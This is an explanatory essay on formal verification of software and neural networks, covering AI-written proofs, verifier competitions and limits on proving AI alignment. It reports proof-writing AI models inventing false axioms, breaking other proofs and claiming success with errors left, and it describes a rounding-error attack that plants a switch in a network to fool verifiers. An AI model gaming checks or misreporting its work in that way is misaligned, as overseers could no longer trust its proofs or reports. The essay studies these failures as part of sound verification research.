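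The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who have criticised program verification since 1979, apply Thompson's argument to machine-checked mathematics in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the AI model that wrote the proof, and that every checker needs another checker. They also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library could undermine everything built on it.

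They are wrong to include the AI model in the list because, as Kang and Kim explain, the checker checks each proof on its own, however the model arrived at it. They also attribute nanoda's failure in July to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the developers describe two unrelated bugs. That explanation would fit the second of the September bugs, though. They are right about the rest of the list, since each tool does depend on another.

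But Thompson's attack requires someone to corrupt the compiler on purpose, and a second compiler can expose it. To test a suspect compiler, an engineer compiles its source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If compilation is deterministic, the two should match exactly, and a hidden alteration will show up as a difference unless the unrelated compiler contains it too. The same idea applies more directly to Philipp's paired proof checkers, which depend on different compilers, so a single corrupted compiler could not make both accept a false certificate.

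## What verification costs, and what AI-written proofs change

A sound checker needs a proof to check, and for decades writing the proof took far more work than writing the program. The standard example is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of code, mostly in C, that took about two person-years to design and write. Its proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq. The post gives about three person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

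Proving seL4 correct therefore took ten times as much work as building it, although some of that work went into tools that later projects could reuse. At the same rate, a product of a million lines would need 2,000 person-years of proof, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. Most products would probably take more work per line than seL4, because they were not designed to be proved correct.

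### Repairing proofs

A proof applies to one version of a program. When programmers change the code, somebody has to find and repair the proof steps that no longer hold. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) count this repair work among the main obstacles to using verified code in products, because products change constantly (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*). Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Apple's engineers are cautious about updating the company's verified cryptographic library because the audits take so long.

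A new version of a prover can break a proof even if the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-copying code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover searches for proofs differently and could no longer find this one. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. An AI agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the prover, so he has a commercial interest in such stories, but anyone can rerun the prover on the repaired code.

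### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small operating-system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its programmers did not write it with proof in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that they verified it in 102 days with the help of AI agents, including the time they needed to invent the method. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

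One of their theorems is that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print to the screen only "hello world", its usual prompts, or one of a short list of error messages. For this to be true, the kernel must start up correctly, load the right program from disk, share eight processor cores without mix-ups and recover from a power cut at any moment.

The xv6 proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and the official model of the RISC-V processor, so it covers the boot code and doesn't depend on the compiler. The first seL4 proof assumed that the boot code and compiler were correct. This takes a lot of tedious work. For example, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 19-digit number, and the proof had to show that this gives the right answer. Working at this level partly explains why xv6 needed about 240 lines of proof for each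 line of code, compared with about 20 for seL4.

Along the way, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model. They also did a lot of the thinking themselves. They designed the intermediate layers of the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. (Zeldovich is also one of the authors of Anthropic's account of OSS-Verify, and the agents were Anthropic's.)

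The paper lists the theorem's limits. The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled that out by running xv6 and typing the command. Unlike seL4's developers, they have not proved that one program can't spy on another.

### Two proofs about Signal

According to a 2026 claim reported by Inc. Russia, an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months.

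*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that does the elliptic-curve arithmetic for Signal. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. It did not cover Signal's protocol, which governs how phones agree on keys and change them.

Sun and colleagues say these hours can't be compared directly with the five months. The five months measure how long the earlier project took on the calendar, not hours worked. Before CryptoProver started, people had also specified every public function, written a set of trusted facts, and decided the order of the proofs. The team had tuned the system on this same library, so it may do worse on others.

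The $466.99 also leaves out what the team spent learning how to run the system. An early version cost $1,452 and reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proofs. An audit then found that 11 of those proofs rested on axioms the AI model had invented, and that ten of the axioms were false. One stated, in effect, that any bytes are the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The instructions had forbidden both inventing axioms and breaking other proofs, but no software enforced them. In a fresh session, the same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so lack of ability was not why it had cheated.

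CryptoProver now automatically rejects any step that adds an axiom, changes a protected specification or breaks another file. When the researchers gave a model the same task without CryptoProver and its checks, the run cost $1,117 and the model reported success even though seven errors remained.

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind verified central parts of the Signal protocol using AI agents and a method they call AlphaProof Code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the cryptographic reasoning and another 5.3 million about the compiled program. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and both times the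 system proved the altered version insecure, which is a good way to check that a specification isn't too weak to catch real flaws.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google has not disclosed the cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the work was cheap. It also notes that the proof does not cover the whole app and that earlier verification work at Signal made the job faster.

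### The price of a line

Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, and estimate that the AI cost a few dollars per line. At the start of the project, one component of an algorithm took them six months. By the end, an AI agent could write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, and people then spent a few days reviewing it.

The work revealed real bugs, including one in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. The faulty function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they differ. It first combines all the differences into one number, d, which is 0 if the lists match and at most 65,535 if they don't. Then it subtracts 1 and drops the last 8 bits, when it should drop 16. If d is 65,535, subtracting 1 gives 65,534, and dropping 8 bits leaves 255, so the function reports a match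 for lists that differ.

At a few dollars a line, verifying a million lines would cost a few million dollars, which a large company could afford. But cryptography is a favourable case, because the programs are short and public standards describe exactly what they should compute. For most software, somebody would first have to work out what the program should do.

Costs also vary widely between proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how well AI models verify Rust programs, describes a model that spent over $500 on one task and then gave up. Proofs that take less work may also prove less. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) compares about six hours of supervising AI agents with six weeks of work by a junior developer, and calls the comparison "illustrative only". Both efforts proved only that an encryption program runs without errors such as overflow, not that it encrypts correctly.

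### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest of these proofs is of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected translating it into Lean to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude did it in 11 days. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Lean's main mathematical library, and the agents produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text) to write it.

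The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that stores every statement and shows how the statements depend on each other. This account comes from the company, but Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to translate the proof, has reviewed the result and praises it highly.

Fermat's Last Theorem is in one respect an easier target than a payroll program, because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. The theorem is about numbers, so no one has to check that a model matches a physical system. Once Lean accepts the proof, the only remaining doubt is whether the checker is sound. Cade Metz of the New York Times points out that software is much messier than mathematics, whose rules have been well established for centuries.

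### SWE-Proof

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested how much a specification helps and whether an AI model can write one. They prepared a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each of 500 problems that users had reported in Python projects, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the problems.

About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test were still wrong for some input. When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none at all. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. (Elsewhere the paper states that 51% failed even among the problems the model solved, and 92% among the rest. These figures imply that fewer than half passed, so the two counts probably measure different things.)

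Most of the bad specifications covered only part of the required behaviour. In one of the 500 problems, a plotting library cut off parts of a chart because it calculated the chart's borders wrongly. The correct specification requires that every point lie inside the borders and that each border touch a point. A specification could easily omit the second condition, and a program that drew the borders much too far out would then pass.

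The benchmark has its own weaknesses. The proofs apply to translations of the Python code into languages that verifiers can handle. Ma and colleagues used tests and AI auditors to check that each translation matches the original, but they could not prove it. They also evaluated only one model, and newer ones may write better specifications.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Long before any of this, in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification could never earn the trust people place in mathematics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

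1. Mathematicians come to trust a proof because other people read it, teach it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and mistakes come to light along the way.
2. People do this only for proofs that interest them.
3. A proof about a real program would be enormously long and full of dull detail.
4. Therefore, nobody would read it, and it would never earn that kind of trust.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They were right that such proofs would be long. The xv6 proof has over three times as many lines per line of code as their example, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports more lines of proof for OSS-Verify than any community could ever read.

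The classic reply is that a machine checks the proof, however long or tedious it is. People then need to test only the checker, which they can do because thousands of them use the same one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich call it a "pleasant benefit" that they don't have to inspect what the agents wrote. The reply works against the argument as stated, because an unread proof that passes a sound checker is as reliable as a well-known one.

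But someone who works through a proof, besides checking the steps, may notice that it never uses one of the assumptions or that the theorem is suspiciously easy, and may then realise that the statement is wrong. Avra Cohn found two swapped wires in her model of the Viper chip only because she was browsing through it. If an agent writes 600,000 lines overnight, nobody has the chance to notice such mistakes.

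An agent can make up for some of this. While verifying SymCrypt, one agent got stuck on a proof because the code was wrong, and it drafted a bug report with a fix. But a proof gets stuck in this way only when the code and the specification disagree. If both contain the same misunderstanding, the proof succeeds and the error goes undetected.

Unread proofs may also be hard to maintain. Sun and colleagues consider it an open question whether people can keep AI-written proofs working as a library changes. AI agents may do the repairs, as one did for Ochem, but then a company that relies on verified software also relies on the AI model's vendor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, which describes getting a 7,800-line compiler proof from Claude in four days, calls that dependence "disconcerting".

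### False confidence

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis also warned that people who believe a system is proved correct tend to remove its other safeguards, so it fails badly when it does fail. Several people who work in verification and testing had similar worries in 2026.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, says there that his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson sells testing and Proofcraft sells expert help, so both have a commercial interest in these warnings. But the warnings also agree with what Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems in 2017, before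 anyone had a commercial stake in AI-written proofs.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but he isn't reassured when somebody says a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for such different things. Tolmach and Klaus discuss how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked a model to translate some of the company's code into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct.

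Press reports can overstate what a proof covers. Tom's Hardware concluded from DeepMind's work that "Signal is safe", although the proof covers only part of the app. DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri was more careful, telling Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can handle all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

### What cheap proofs do for each premise

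AI has made premise 1, that someone can obtain a proof at a bearable cost, true for many more programs. So far these are mostly small programs or parts of larger ones, and nobody has published a comparable proof for a product with millions of lines of code.

AI-written proofs also help with premise 3, that the model matches what runs. A team that doesn't have to write the proof by hand can use a much more detailed model, as the xv6 project did in its proofs about compiled code and individual processor steps. This removes some assumptions, but the proof still assumes that the chip behaves as modeled.

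AI-written proofs only slightly strengthen premise 2, that the specification captures what people want. Ho and colleagues used some of these proofs to test their specifications, for example by proving that decryption reverses encryption, and ran the specifications on official examples. Such checks catch mistakes in translating a standard into Lean, but they can't show that the standard is what users need. Where no standard exists, people still have to decide what the program should do. If the agent also writes the specification, premise 2 may be less secure than when experts did everything by hand.

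Making proofs less expensive does not support premise 4, that the checker is sound, and AI makes that premise riskier to rely on because models have turned out to be good at finding soundness bugs. Ho and colleagues report that even in ordinary use, models still try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions or weaker goals, so people have to read every main theorem before they rely on it.

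## What has been proved about neural networks

The AI models that write proofs about other software are themselves software, so one can try to prove things about them too. Their core is a neural network, a program that turns one list of numbers into another. A network that recognises pictures takes the brightness of each pixel and produces a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". The class with the highest score is its answer. The network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and then often applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. After training, the network is one long formula, which a verifier can use as its model.

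The specification is harder to write. Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so people train networks for the job instead of writing an ordinary program. Researchers therefore mostly verify a narrower property that can be stated without defining a cat.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it assigns the same class to x₀ and every input within distance ε of it. The distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single number in the input. Local robustness matters because a change too small for people to notice can make an ordinary network misclassify a picture of a cat.

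In one common test, a picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and ε is a single step, so each number can go up by one, down by one or stay the same. This allows up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, which is far too many to test.

To prove that a network is robust at a picture, a verifier calculates limits on the network's scores across all slightly altered versions of that picture. *Veriphi* (2026) uses a standard criterion: the lowest possible score of the right class must exceed the highest possible score of every other class. If "cat" scores at least 5 on every version and no other class scores more than 4, the network is robust at that picture. If "cat" can score as low as 3, the question stays open, because "cat" may score 3 on one version and "dog" may score 4 on another.

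### Bounds and case splits

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for an input x between 0 and 2. The simplest way to find limits for y is interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives y a lower limit of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper limit of 2 − 0 = 2.

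Splitting the problem at x = 1 gives the true range. If x is at most 1, the second term is 0 and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y always lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic is sound, but it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. (The eBPF verifier rejects the safe program with the 800-byte buffer for the same reason.)

The error can grow quickly with the number of layers. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise limits with intervals in parts of some small networks. This moved the limits on the output by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well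 in practice.

Better tools enclose each unit between straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU runs from −1 to 1, then ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below λz, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example z is x − 1, so ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least λ(x − 1). Because x is never negative, ReLU(x) is simply x. This gives

x − x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − λ(x − 1)

The left side is x/2, which is never below 0. With λ = 0 the right side can reach 2, but with λ = 1 it is always 1. A good choice of λ therefore gives the true range without splitting. In a real network, the verifier adjusts a separate λ for each unit, and graphics processors can do this for many units at once.

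In larger networks even the best lines usually leave a gap, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns 0. With every unit fixed as on or off, the network is a simple linear formula. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Verifiers can skip many of these. They don't need to split a unit whose limits show that it is always on or always off, and they can rule out combinations that are impossible. In the example, the second unit can't be on while the first is off, because x would have to be above 1 and below 0. In the worst case, the number of combinations left to check still grows exponentially with n.

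### The aircraft-collision networks

A ReLU network can imitate a circuit, so verifying the network is hard for the same reason that it is hard to find an input that turns on a circuit's output. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, the unit ReLU(1 − x − y) returns 1 when "x or y" is false and 0 when it is true. The unit ReLU(y − x) does the same for "x or not y". A network that adds up one such unit for each condition counts the conditions that an input violates.

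Fractional values would break this construction, because x = y = ½ makes both units return 0. Adding x − ReLU(2x − 1) to the total for each variable rules them out, since this term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total can then reach 0 only if some choice of true and false meets all the conditions. Anyone who could quickly check whether a network's output can reach 0 could therefore quickly solve any logical puzzle of this kind.

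Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that Katz and colleagues used a reduction like this in 2017 to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The same researchers applied their verifier, Reluplex, to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each unit can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. There were 186 statements to check. In the original runs, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

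These networks are now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 statements with a limit of about two minutes per statement. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Many of the proofs took only a couple of seconds, partly because modern tools run on much faster hardware and partly because they avoid most of the splitting.

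### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. Each tool receives a network, a statement about it to prove or refute, and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, has won every year since 2021. In 2025 it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT in a field of seven (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

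In 2026 the number of competing tools grew to 13, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 statements in the main track. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 statements and receiving no penalty for a wrong answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The table shows the winner's results on six of the 2026 tests.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Statements | Proved | Refuted |
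|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

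α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about VGG-16, an image-recognition network and the largest network in the competition. Each statement concerns a single photograph and allows changes to it, in some cases to only one pixel and in others to the whole picture. The proofs therefore provide almost no information about how VGG-16 handles other photographs.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of the 200 statements about them. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to approximate with straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this test, also left out statements that a simple method could easily prove.

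Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 statements about the transformers. These proofs may all be valid, but no other tool proved more than 123 statements, and this test is bad at exposing false proofs. The test's designers had left out nearly all pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that reported every statement as proved would have scored very well.

Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools at least once for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample, so a verifier's answer can't always be trusted on its own. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a test with deliberately planted counterexamples that are hard to find. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check, like the certificates some solvers produce.

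The overall success rate of 94% also depends on which statements people submit. In a harder test, which used networks trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 statements. Such training also reduces accuracy. One of these networks classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% when each number in a picture could change by two steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, and a network that misclassifies about four pictures in ten is of little use even if it resists small changes.

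Even a change of eight steps is small, and a shadow or a slight turn of the head can alter a picture far more. One test instead allows the camera to move, which is closer to what happens to a robot. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 statements in that test, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some statements cover much more than the surroundings of one input. One group of 80 is about whether a network that controls a simulated drone will bring it to a stable position from anywhere in a certain region. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of these statements and refuted the other 12. This useful property does not depend on a list of example inputs. Proving it is feasible partly because six numbers describe the drone's state. The proofs also rely on a second small network that approximates how the drone moves, and no theorem shows that a real drone moves the same way.

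### Transformers and language models

A few projects have begun to prove things about language models. Most published examples concern GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters and chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adapts robustness proofs to GPT-2, which first turns each token of a text into a list of 768 numbers. The method tries to prove that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same if those numbers change slightly. The experiment tested 50 texts for each size of change. Each proof covers only the next token after one text. A slight change to the numbers is also hard to interpret, because most nearby lists correspond to no token, and replacing one word with another usually changes the numbers much more.

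*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make it easier to verify. In a model of GPT-2's size, it replaces a small circuit that deals with quotation marks with a short program whose behaviour is known. It then proves several properties of that circuit for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The result, in the paper's words, "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

Other work concerns whole replies. According to *Veriphi*, the verifier *BEAVER* (2025) systematically explores the texts that a language model can generate. It handles rules that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues, such as a ban on a certain word. When it finds a violation, it can therefore discard every text that begins the same way. This saves a lot of work, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens.

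Current frontier models are much larger than any of these networks. The companies that make the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, but *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, notes that new language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 300 billion would have about 2,200 times as many as VGG-16 and four million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. One of the paper's headings is "Verified Models Are Not Real Models". The paper exaggerates a little, since it puts the competition's networks at a few million parameters at most, but nobody has published a robustness proof for a frontier model.

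Memory is one obstacle. The weights of a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units take up about 4 GB, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed almost 27 GB to calculate the limits on its output. They halved this by dividing the work between two processors. More processors would allow larger networks, but would not tighten the limits or remove the need to split the problem into cases.

### Rounding errors

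Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Networks in use calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after nearly every step. The model in the proof therefore differs from what runs, as it did in the proof about absolute values, which assumed integers of unlimited size.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Evaluated from left to right in the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has and rounds down to 2⁵³. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware and software or change from one run to the next.

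Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker builds a sum like this one into a network so that the network behaves normally when the result is 1 and assigns the wrong classes when it is 0. A verifier that adds in the first order correctly computes the exact result, 1, and proves that the network is robust. On a machine that adds in the second order, the same network misclassifies most of its inputs. All the verifiers tested in the paper were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

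An earlier attack by Jia and Rinard (2021) also exploited rounding, but Szász and colleagues point out that it works only if the verifier and the real network use different numbers of digits. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. Using the same format for both would stop that attack but not the newer one. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help either, because the network rounds its results when it runs.

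These attacks need someone who deliberately plants the switch and knows about the machine that will run the network. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. Such near-ties occur, and the 2026 competition made a rule for them. If a supposed counterexample misses by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run the network, both the tool that found it and any tool that proved no counterexample exists get full points.

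Verifiers could avoid the problem if the real network used fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors have a known limit, or if engineers fixed the order of every addition. Either would restrict how people build and run networks. Szász and colleagues argue that proving robustness for every order in which a machine might add the numbers is much harder than proving it for exact arithmetic.

### Robustness and honesty

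A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer to similar inputs, not that the answer is correct. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. A similar theorem for a language model might state that small changes to a question never change the reply. If the reply were false, the model would give the same false reply to every similar question.

Proving that a system is honest would require a formal definition of honesty, which would have to refer to what is true or to what the system represents internally as true. A definition of harmlessness would have to cover what happens after people act on a reply or the system acts by itself. Robustness avoids these difficulties by taking the network's own answer to x₀ as the standard. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that even deciding which properties to verify is harder for models that generate text or pictures than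 for classifiers.

The sentence filters in the competition come closest to a property that matters for honesty. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks, and one of the filters is supposed to recognise that question however the user phrases it. To state this formally, the designers used software to write many variants of each question, used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The task is to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box as the question.

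Of the 1,080 statements about this filter and a similar one for medical questions, 662 were false. The 418 proofs cover only the small filters, not the language model that produces the numbers. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the chatbot answers truthfully once the filter recognises the question.

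## Does the argument from ordinary systems carry over to advanced AI?

If a restaurant's payment system can charge people wrongly after a successful check, it may seem hopeless to prove that an advanced AI will behave well. Sceptics reason roughly like this:

1. Engineers cannot fully verify even modest ordinary systems.
2. Advanced AI is harder in every respect that made those systems hard to verify.
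3. Therefore, proofs cannot assure how an advanced AI will behave.

Premise 1 is true if "fully" verifying a system means verifying it without any assumptions, but no bridge meets that standard either, and people reasonably rely on bridges. The premise is false if full verification means proving something people care about from assumptions they have good reason to believe. The xv6 proof, for example, covers a whole small operating-system kernel down to its compiled code. The true version of premise 1 therefore supports only the conclusion that any proof about an advanced AI will rest on assumptions. How much such a proof is worth depends on how good those assumptions are, which is the subject of premise 2.

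### Where AI is harder

| System | Specification | Surroundings | Size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | Two conditions | A list in memory | A page or so of code | Rare |
| xv6 kernel | What may appear on the screen | A processor, a disk and a user | 6,657 lines | With each new version |
| Simulated drone with a neural network | Reach a stable position | Six numbers and a model of flight | A small network | None after training |
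| General AI agent | Nobody has a complete one | People, companies and the internet | Often hundreds of billions of parameters or more | Frequent retraining, new tools |

Premise 2 is clearly right about specifications. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of a chatbot that must not misinform people. Banning false statements isn't enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and nobody knows in advance where a user will post the chatbot's reply. Engineers can sometimes avoid a hard definition by specifying what the whole system must do. A car's braking system has to recognise pedestrians, which nobody can define mathematically, but the rule "stay two metres away from every object" doesn't require that definition. Nobody has found a comparable rule for an assistant that answers any question.

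The surroundings are also harder to model. Verifiers usually deal with uncertainty by letting the surroundings do anything. This works when one of three flight sensors may fail. It doesn't work on a road, because a driver who may do anything can always cause a crash, whatever the driving program does. Engineers have to assume that other drivers stay within certain limits, so the proof holds only when they do. An AI agent on the internet is harder still to verify. Suppose it must never cause a fault in anybody else's server. Even an ordinary, permitted request could set off an undiscovered bug in an old database. To prove that this can't happen, engineers would need a model of every server the agent might reach, including its unknown bugs.

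Premise 2 is only partly right about size. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing library Hypothesis, calls the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about". His reason is that even a few billion parameters are far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The results of the neural network competition support him for properties that depend on the details of the network, but some properties don't depend on them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) mentions a network whose last step clips its result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. If this network returns a number at all, the number lies between 0 and 1, however many parameters the network has. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a researcher's intuition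 that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The clipped network is a counterexample, though the property proved is a simple one.

Changes to ordinary software can also invalidate old proofs, though AI agents have made those proofs easier to repair. But a programmer who edits one function leaves most of the program unchanged, whereas further training can alter every weight in a network at once, so less of an old proof may still hold.

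An AI model may also search for gaps in its specification, which an ordinary program doesn't do. This difference matters at least as much as size. The proof-writing models that learned to exploit their checkers are an example. An assumption that fails on only one input in a billion is not safe if a capable system is looking for that input. Testing measures how often failures occur under ordinary use, so the possibility of such a search makes proof more attractive than testing, but it also makes every false assumption behind a proof more dangerous.

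### Alignment as a question for an algorithm

Melo and colleagues claim that whether an AI is aligned is undecidable. They suppose that people have already written a judge, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". An AI counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every possible AI. They illustrate this with an AI that runs the supposed verifier on itself and then does the opposite, like the program Contrary in the proof of the halting theorem.

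This is a correct application of an old theorem, and Melo and colleagues say themselves that they are rephrasing established results. It doesn't show that any particular AI is impossible to verify. They draw the same lesson as the advocates of designing programs for proof, which is that developers should build alignment in from the start instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. One of their constructions works for any model that always finishes:

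1. Run the model on the input.
2. Run the judge on the model's output.
3. If the judge accepts the output, return it. Otherwise return a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept, such as a refusal.

The proof that this system is aligned has two cases, like the proof about absolute values. Either the judge accepted the model's output, or the system returned the fixed reply, which the judge also accepts. The proof doesn't use the model's weights, so it stays equally short however many parameters the model has.

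But the theorem's value depends on the judge. If the judge rejected only swearing, the system could explain how to rob a bank and still count as aligned, as long as it didn't swear. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. If the judge is another neural network, the theorem shows only that this second network accepted every reply.

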